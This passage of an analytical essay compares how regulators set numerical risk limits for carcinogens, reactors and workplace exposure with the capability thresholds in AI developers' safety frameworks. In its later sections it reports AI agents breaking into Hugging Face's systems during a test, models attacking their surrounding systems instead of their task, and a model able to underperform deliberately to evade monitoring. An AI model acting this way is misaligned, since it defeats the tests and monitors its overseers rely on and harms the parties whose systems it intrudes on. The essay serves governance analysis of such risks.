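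Kelly traced the number to a 1959 food scare, when small amounts of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving. The government asked the National Cancer Institute how to establish safe levels of such substances. In 1961, two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, published a method for planning animal tests. The method required a definition of "safe," so for the sake of discussion they assumed a cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, a number Mantel later said they had just pulled out of a hat.

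Under a 1958 law, farmers could give cattle a cancer-causing drug only if no residue remained in the meat. Whether a laboratory finds a residue depends on how sensitive its test is, so the FDA had to specify how small an amount the test must detect. In 1973 it borrowed an existing figure and proposed the amount that would carry a cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. The final rule of 1977 relaxed this to 1 in a million, which the FDA described as the highest lifetime risk that is "essentially zero". The FDA stated that this figure was not a definition of acceptable residues. It had asked for public comments on the threshold and received two.

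Other agencies adopted the one-in-a-million figure as they began to assess cancer risks. EPA's 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites made it a starting point for discussion and described risks of up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable. According to Kelly, many officials treated one in a million as the requirement in practice.

This history shows that no one derived the figure from evidence about harm, or debated it much. Kelly also argues that the figure is too strict, citing the cost of cleaning up waste sites and a survey of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies had in effect accepted risks of about 1 in 10,000. The history does not show that the figure is too strict, and the agencies may have accepted too much risk.

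The number of people who bear the risk is a more useful test. If 10,000 people live near a waste site, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million means 0.01 expected cancers, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 means 1 expected cancer. If 250 million people eat a contaminated food, the same risks mean 250 and 25,000 expected cancers. This is a reason to be stricter about widespread exposures than about local ones. But Kelly found that agencies applied the 1-in-a-million figure to waste sites and not to air or drinking water.

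An experiment could not confirm that a dose meets the standard, since that would take about 3 million animals without a single tumour, so regulators have to extrapolate from much higher doses. Kelly notes that their estimates are upper bounds and the true risk may be lower.

### The 0.1% goal for nuclear reactors

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a more deliberate attempt to choose a number. Early American regulators judged whether a reactor posed "undue risk" without estimating the risk they were accepting, and no method for estimating it existed until 1975. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended explicit numerical goals, and the NRC adopted a final set in 1986.

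One goal limits the average person's risk of immediate death from a reactor accident, for people within a mile of a plant, to 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The other goal limits cancer deaths caused by the plant, among people within 10 miles, to 0.1% of cancer deaths from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people each year, the first goal allows 5 deaths per 10 million people each year. If 20% of people die of cancer from other causes, the second allows about 2 extra deaths per 10,000 people over a lifetime.

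The NRC chose the 0.1% ratio, although the background death rates come from data. It explained that the ratio was low enough for people living nearby to have "no special concern" about the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Other proposals used different comparisons. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested a limit of 1 death in 100,000 a year for the person most at risk. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year, a risk that people normally accept in daily life. The advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed limiting nuclear plants to 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer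 than 2. Each comparison is reasonable, and there is no way to tell from the evidence which one to use.

How strict the 0.1% goal is also depends on the area over which risk is averaged. The NRC first proposed to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of the exposure from an accident would be much closer to the plant, so averaging over 10 miles gives a higher estimate and makes the goal harder to meet. However, the average does not rise with the number of people nearby, so a reactor near a city and one in a desert can both meet the goal, even though the same accident would kill far more people near the city.

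Risks this small can't be observed in death records, so engineers estimate them by modelling how accidents could unfold. These estimates are most uncertain for the later stages, when radiation escapes and reaches people. The NRC and its advisers therefore also considered targets for earlier stages, including a core melt less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million. With 100 reactors, the core-melt target would allow about one melt a century. The NRC left that target out of its final goals, but the advisory committee continued to recommend it.

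In 1983, the NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The goals do not replace detailed safety regulations. The advisory committee wanted the staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to decide whether a particular plant was safe.

### Workplace limits and what industry could achieve

ACGIH calls its workplace exposure limits threshold limit values. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem questioned the independence of these limits. They found that unpublished information from companies was important in setting limits for 104 substances and was the only basis for 15 of them. Some company employees who served as consultants were primarily responsible for the limits on their own employers' products.

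In *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), Roach and Rappaport compared the limits with the human studies that ACGIH had cited in 1976. They found 158 data sets that gave both an exposure and the share of people affected. Where the exposure was at or below the limit, only 11 data sets showed no harmful effects, and in 8 everyone was affected. The limits correlated strongly with the exposures measured in the studies, but poorly with the share of people affected. The 1986 edition gave similar results. Roach and Rappaport concluded that limits justified by industrial experience reflected what people thought industry could achieve.

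The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A committee that relies on workplace studies can only choose limits near the exposures studied, just as a NOAEL must be one of the doses tested. Companies also tend to control the most toxic chemicals most tightly, which would produce a correlation even if ACGIH considered only health. And if every limit were equally protective, there would be no reason to expect more harm at higher limits.

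The harm found at or below the limits is more serious evidence. ACGIH answers that its committees consider only health and aim to protect nearly all workers, but this describes their intentions and does not explain the cases in which every worker studied was affected. ACGIH could defend those limits only if the effects were too mild to count as harm or the studies were unreliable. The criticism applies to the 1976 and 1986 editions, so it does not show how well current limits protect workers.

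Until the end of 2004, Germany openly based its limits for carcinogens on feasibility. It set "technical reference concentrations" at the lowest level that the best available technology could reasonably achieve. *The risk-based concept for carcinogenic substances* (Committee for Hazardous Substances (AGS), 2013) describes two problems with these limits. People assumed that they were as safe as the health-based limits for other chemicals, although the remaining cancer risk was often unknown and varied greatly between substances. Companies also had little incentive in practice to keep reducing exposure below the limit, although the law required it.

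The committee replaced this system with two levels of risk for someone exposed eight hours a day over a 40-year working life. Workers should not be exposed above the "tolerable" risk, which is 4 extra cancers per 1,000 people. Below the "acceptable" risk, initially 4 in 10,000, employers need not add protection for the time being. Between the two, employers must keep reducing exposure, and their duties become stricter as the risk rises.

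Scientists use animal or human data to convert these risks into concentrations for each substance. For benzene, the 2012 list gives 1.9 milligrams per cubic metre as tolerable and 0.2 as acceptable. This roughly tenfold difference matches the difference in risk, as it would if risk were proportional to dose. For trichloroethene, a solvent, the figures are 60 and 33, so risk is not proportional to dose for every substance.

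The evidence about harm therefore determines the concentrations but not the levels of risk. The committee justified 4 in 1,000 by comparing it with a farm worker's risk of dying in an accident and a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. Farming is dangerous, so a comparison with office work would have supported a much lower figure.

Feasibility also influenced the committee's acceptable risk level, which began at 4 in 10,000 because a further reduction often seemed impossible at the time. The committee planned to lower it to 4 in 100,000 by 2018 at the latest, to match the cancer risk from the general environment. *Novelle der Gefahrstoffverordnung* (Weigl, 2024), a presentation on changes to the German rules, still lists 4 in 10,000. DGUV says that the committee's standards ignore socio-economic factors, unlike the European Union's binding limits. That may be true of the calculations for each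 substance, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason given for starting at 4 in 10,000.

Germany put the complete scheme into its Hazardous Substances Ordinance in December 2024, according to *Verordnung zur Änderung der Gefahrstoffverordnung und anderer Arbeitsschutzverordnungen*, a briefing from Lower Saxony's labour inspectorate.

### Political choices and explicit targets

The table puts several of these figures on a common scale, along with ICRP's estimate for a worker who receives the maximum permitted radiation dose every year.

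| Figure | Who bears the risk | Added lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's "essentially zero" level | People who eat meat | 1 in 1,000,000 of developing cancer |
| NRC cancer goal | People within 10 miles of a reactor | About 2 in 10,000 of dying of cancer |
| German acceptable risk | Workers exposed for 40 years | 4 in 10,000 of developing cancer |
| German tolerable risk | Workers exposed for 40 years | 4 in 1,000 of developing cancer |
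| ICRP dose limit | Workers exposed from age 18 to 65 | 36 in 1,000 of dying of cancer |

Some of the differences are justified. The FDA's figure marks a risk too small to consider, while ICRP's limit marks the highest tolerable risk. Workers are paid and can be trained and monitored, whereas people who eat meat may not know that they are exposed. But the ICRP limit and the German tolerable risk are both upper limits for workers, and the ICRP limit allows nine times the risk. The ratio would be higher if both counted deaths.

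Differences like these support the view that tolerable risk is a political choice. The NRC's advisory committee described setting the criteria as "predominantly social and political" and treated estimating risk as a separate, technical task. Kelly argues that the people exposed, or their health officials, should decide what is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies its nuclear risk approach to other major industries but does not insist on identical limits, because some hazards are more readily acceptable than others.

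Regulators still have reasons to state a number. When they approve a reactor or permit a carcinogen, they accept some risk whether or not they state it, and an unstated risk is harder to challenge. Under the old German limits, some substances carried much more risk than others, but this became visible only when the committee calculated the risk of each. An explicit target also lets regulators notice when they are spending heavily on a small risk and neglecting a larger one.

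The stronger objection to explicit targets is that they can make a rough estimate look like a measurement. The advisory committee warned in 1987 that risk models could not produce precise values, because the data were uncertain and the analyses always incomplete. A manufacturer or plant owner who must show a risk below 10⁻⁶ may also be tempted to adjust doubtful assumptions until the estimate meets the target. The FAA and NRC limit this danger by keeping design rules that apply regardless of the calculated risk. Where risk estimates are poor, those rules probably provide more protection than the target does.

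The FDA's proposal drew two comments, which shows that publishing a number does not guarantee a public debate about it. The NRC held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, then evaluated its draft goals for two years. During the evaluation, its staff checked whether the goals would have changed several earlier decisions. Those decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but the staff cautioned that this result depended on how they applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

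## The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum frequency for disasters, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. Each large developer writes these thresholds into its own safety framework, interprets them and can amend them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the frameworks began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

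### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The second threshold concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of these specialists.

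The third threshold contains no number and concerns misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies once two conditions are met. People must rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets. The system must also be capable enough of independent action and concealment that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

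The fourth threshold, for automated research, contains several numbers. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the speed with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

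Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, with a factor of three from extra computation and another factor of three from better algorithms. Two years of progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this definition twice in under five months. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The April version specified progress. The July version added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose computation and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, for a ninefold total. If computation then stops growing while AI tools raise the gain from algorithms to ninefold,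 total progress is still ninefold. The model does not cross the threshold, even though AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic says it tests for AI research ability before similar ability in fields such as energy or robotics because AI research is easier to assess and faster progress there could lead to all the other threats. But it does not derive the doubling from evidence about how fast progress can go before safeguards fall behind.

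### Commitments that Anthropic changed

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold could in principle halt a model's development and deployment. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause both if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, and GovAI reports that later versions kept the promise. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the required safeguards.

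The 2026 policy instead separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. For the weapons thresholds, it will keep its current safeguards, including automated filters and access controls, or use stronger ones, and extend them to more uses. For automated research, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

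Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

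The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated research threshold and no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The commitment doesn't cover the situation described in the collective action argument, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but outsiders can't check this statement of intent against a threshold.

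An earlier change removed the closest equivalent of a toxicologist's uncertainty factor. The 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), so that Anthropic's tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024, it replaced the requirement with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect capability.

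The same revision dropped a rule about how much computation to spend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Finally, it made a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently a trigger for further evaluation rather than for stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability, at the level first chosen, called for them.

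These reasons are mostly sound as criticisms of the old numbers. A sixfold buffer that no one can measure gives little protection. But Anthropic removed its number before it had a better one, whereas toxicologists kept their factor of 100, which also had a weak empirical basis, while they gathered data that could replace parts of it.

### OpenAI's death toll and speed multiple

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, but it does not claim to have calculated the figures.

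The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create an unprecedented danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
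| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

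OpenAI illustrates the last threshold with a generation of progress that takes only four weeks, which would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, a year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice that pace, it would be worth an 81-fold increase (9²), and at five times that pace, about 59,000-fold (9⁵). The companies use different baselines, and OpenAI's High threshold triggers stronger security earlier, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI is less cautious overall. But both companies are trying to identify when research becomes too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI worries that a major acceleration would outpace its oversight, but does not explain how that worry leads to a factor of five.

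OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures its threshold for new weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline serves the same purpose as the untreated group in an animal study. If developers compared each model with the previous one, a series of small increases could pass unnoticed, even though eight increases of 10% would more than double the total.

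When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have security controls during development and, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For self-improvement, the High level requires only the security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models, and that the framework did not discuss its capability tests in detail.

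The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the tracked abilities, because OpenAI judged that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, partly because developers cannot fully study them without classified information. To be tracked, a risk has to be measurable as well as severe. This makes the thresholds more practical, but a grave risk can remain without a threshold because no one knows how to test for it.

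### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply a Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Acting when danger cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and provides a safety margin without setting a number.

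By then OpenAI was also dealing with an accident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It attributes the slower pace to both the accident and the evidence about Astra, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed development. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

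On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen that test during training, OpenAI built another from 20 recent flaws. During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

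This is strong evidence of dangerous ability. It less clearly meets the exact wording of the definition, which refers to unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, while OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not wait for a count, which was sensible for a safety decision but shows that the threshold depends on judgement.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning, having concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor. In tests where the models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, the predecessor tried to 56% of the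 time and Astra never did.

The framework does not state what refusal rate would be enough. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. The actual figure could differ because real attempts are not independent, the test used requests chosen to be difficult, and other safeguards may stop an attack that the model does not refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests that the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. But none of these results can be converted into a probability that thousands of people will be harmed, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining risk is small enough. An update to the system card cautions that seeing no failures in the alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

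In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it was still planning the revision.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps people with low to moderate resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines probability with severity, so this wording is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the framework gives no figure for either. One of its levels for AI research is the ability to automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

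Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are test results chosen to give warning before a model is likely to reach a critical level. In its first framework, in 2024, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

By contrast, the August 2025 framework from Elon Musk's company xAI sets numerical limits on test results. xAI aims for models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons and similar dangers, and that lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone with the test questions can check compliance. However, the limits apply to a model's behaviour rather than its ability, and xAI does not connect them to an amount of harm. If a million people each asked one dangerous question, a rate of 1 in 20 would produce 50,000 answers. The harm from those answers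 would depend on how useful they were, which the rate does not measure.

### Which steps are missing

The next table compares the two most detailed frameworks with the eight steps from evidence to a limit.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endpoint | Catastrophe, with COVID-19 as the comparison for new weapons | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
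| 2. Dose | What a model can help people do, or how much it speeds up research | The same |
| 3. Data | Tests of capability and behaviour | Automated tests, with expert studies where needed |
| 4. Dose-response curve | None | None |
| 5. Point of departure | A level of ability described in words | The same, with test scores chosen in advance as indicators |
| 6. Margin | No number since 2024 | Treats test results as a minimum estimate of ability, with no number |
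| 7. Tolerable risk | Catastrophe not "significantly" more likely | Risk "sufficiently" minimized |
| 8. Compliance | A risk report every three to six months | Capability and safeguards reports reviewed by an internal group |

The endpoints are reasonably clear, and the developers collect a lot of data. But without a curve that relates a model's ability to the amount of harm, they can't calculate how much the danger grows as a model approaches a threshold, or how much safer a slightly lower threshold would be. They take their points of departure from descriptions of how a disaster could happen, while toxicologists take theirs from the doses at which animals fell ill.

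Step 8 has become harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on sabotage risk. A model may also hide its ability, which a chemical cannot do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of ability in such cases, but no one has established how far above the measured ability that estimate should be.

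Step 7 also depends partly on what other companies do. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it announces the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a risk that others already impose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

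The American goal for nuclear reactors is also relative, since it limits the added risk to 0.1% of the risk from other causes. But those causes are mostly ordinary accidents and cancers, which do not increase when someone builds a reactor. The background risk in AI comes largely from other developers, and it can keep rising because each of them can use the same argument. OpenAI's conditions limit this rise, but they would work better if they included a figure for a "meaningful" increase.

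### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to fill in several of these steps. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties on thresholds.

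For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk or of how readily the model misbehaves. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and signatories must justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin to allow for improvements after testing, tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, and safeguards that people circumvent. Where tiers are unsuitable, signatories may use other criteria.

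These duties closely match steps 2, 6 and 7. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can formally comply by describing its margin qualitatively and deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

Judged only by their wording, the signatories' frameworks meet these demands unevenly. A fivefold increase in research speed can be measured, at least in principle, but "significantly help" can't be measured until someone decides how much help is significant. Precautions such as Google DeepMind's early alerts and OpenAI's cautious reading of test results address the causes of uncertainty that the Code lists, but they don't show that the margin is large enough. Astra also reached the highest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so OpenAI would need to add a higher tier or rely on other criteria for the next warning.

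The frameworks may be incomplete. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so a gap in the policy does not prove that the company has broken the Code.

### Whether to limit capability or risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends capability thresholds on the grounds that capability is easier to measure than risk. A developer can test whether a model can write working attack software, but to estimate the risk, it must also predict who will obtain the model, what they will attempt, and how effective safeguards and defenders will be.

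Koessler and colleagues accept much of this argument. They would choose the thresholds by working backwards from a tolerable risk, but would still base most decisions on capability. Developers would have to explain why they set each threshold where they did, but would not need a precise risk estimate for every release.

Astra's release supports this position. The capability threshold worked as an alarm, prompting additional safeguards while the model was still in development. But the decision to release the model depended on whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which the threshold could not determine. OpenAI made that judgment without a published risk limit. Capability thresholds can postpone such decisions and identify the models that require them, but developers still have to make them.

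Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have replaced the methods of established safety engineering with vaguer ones, and so accept lower standards of safety than society demands of systems such as nuclear plants. In their view, deciding how much risk to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation, but developers have taken over that decision.

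Without a stated probability, no one can show that an AI framework is a particular number of times laxer than the aviation standard, but the difference in method is easier to see. Aircraft designers must follow design rules as well as meet a numerical target, and a regulator checks their work. An AI developer chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and usually judges its own safeguards. Outside rules don't guarantee good evidence, and companies in established industries have influenced some workplace limits, for example. But outside rules do make it harder for a company to relax a limit when it becomes inconvenient.

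The developers accept part of this criticism. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets the long-term goal of producing safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. It warns that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

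### Numbers borrowed from other industries

Some critics want explicit limits on the probability of disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called on companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, a level he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the target of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years that American regulators considered in the 1980s.

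If losing control killed all 8 billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million would mean 80 expected deaths a year. A stricter limit than for a reactor is easy to defend, because most people would survive a reactor accident and could recover and learn from it. Verifying the limit is much harder, since by the rule of three it would take 300 million years without a loss of control. AI developers also cannot calculate the risk as aircraft engineers do, because they have no comparable failure rates for a model that might deceive its monitors.

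Borrowing a limit on individual risk causes a different problem. The American reactor goal allows about 5 immediate deaths a year per 10 million people living within a mile of a plant. Applied to all 340 million Americans, the same rate would allow 170 deaths a year. That would permit an AI-assisted attack that killed 1,000 people about once every six years, which few people would accept. The reactor goal was designed for the small number of people living near a plant, so it is a poor guide to how often an entire country should tolerate a mass killing.

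A usable AI risk limit would need to state the size of the disaster, the period and the group of developers it covers. If ten companies may each impose a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is close to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's definition of severe harm already gives a size. Choosing the probability is a political decision, as it was for reactors, and a regulator could make it before anyone can estimate AI risk precisely. The limit would at least give developers a fixed target when deciding how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards.

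## Proxy measures for AI danger: compute, prediction loss and test scores

A developer that accepted a limit on risk would still need something to measure while building a model, as a toxicologist measures a dose in milligrams. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, how well the model predicts text, and its scores on tests of ability. None of these causes harm directly, so each can serve as a dose only to the extent that harm rises with it.

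### Training compute

Developers can estimate training computation before a run begins. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

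The Act's recitals, which give the drafters' reasons, describe computation as one approximation of a model's capabilities. They describe the threshold as an initial one that regulators should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. A developer may argue that its model is safe despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below that threshold.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an interim threshold until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA was 10²³, a thousand times lower, which crudely allowed for the kind of harm a model might do. Neither the order nor the Act bases its numbers on evidence about how harm rises with computation. President Trump revoked the order in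 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute trigger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in 15 months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a trigger of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶, which would offset only those 15 months. To keep catching models of the same ability, a legislature would have to divide its figure by six every year, and the law would gradually reach much smaller developers.

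Training after the main run causes another problem for compute thresholds. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. SB 53 counts the computation used in both stages, but the total doesn't measure how effectively a developer used it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor. Yet Ho and colleagues find that GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models usually gain in a year.

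By 2026, some of the most capable models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in American laws. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), relays a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer operations than that, and often far fewer. McCandlish wrote "most", so Anthropic may still have a model that brings it under those laws. But a regulator who examined only models above the threshold would miss some of the most capable ones. This is a serious fault in a first filter, the role that Koessler and colleagues recommend for computation. A first filter may catch harmless models, because closer tests will clear them, but it must not let dangerous ones through.

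### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Prediction loss is a more direct measure of ability than computation, because it measures what the training achieved. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens at three successive points in a text. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4 here, so the model predicts this text as well as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

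In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques build on the result. Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

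Loss is also a practical measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike exam scores, doesn't reach a ceiling. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, when a model has had less opportunity to do damage.

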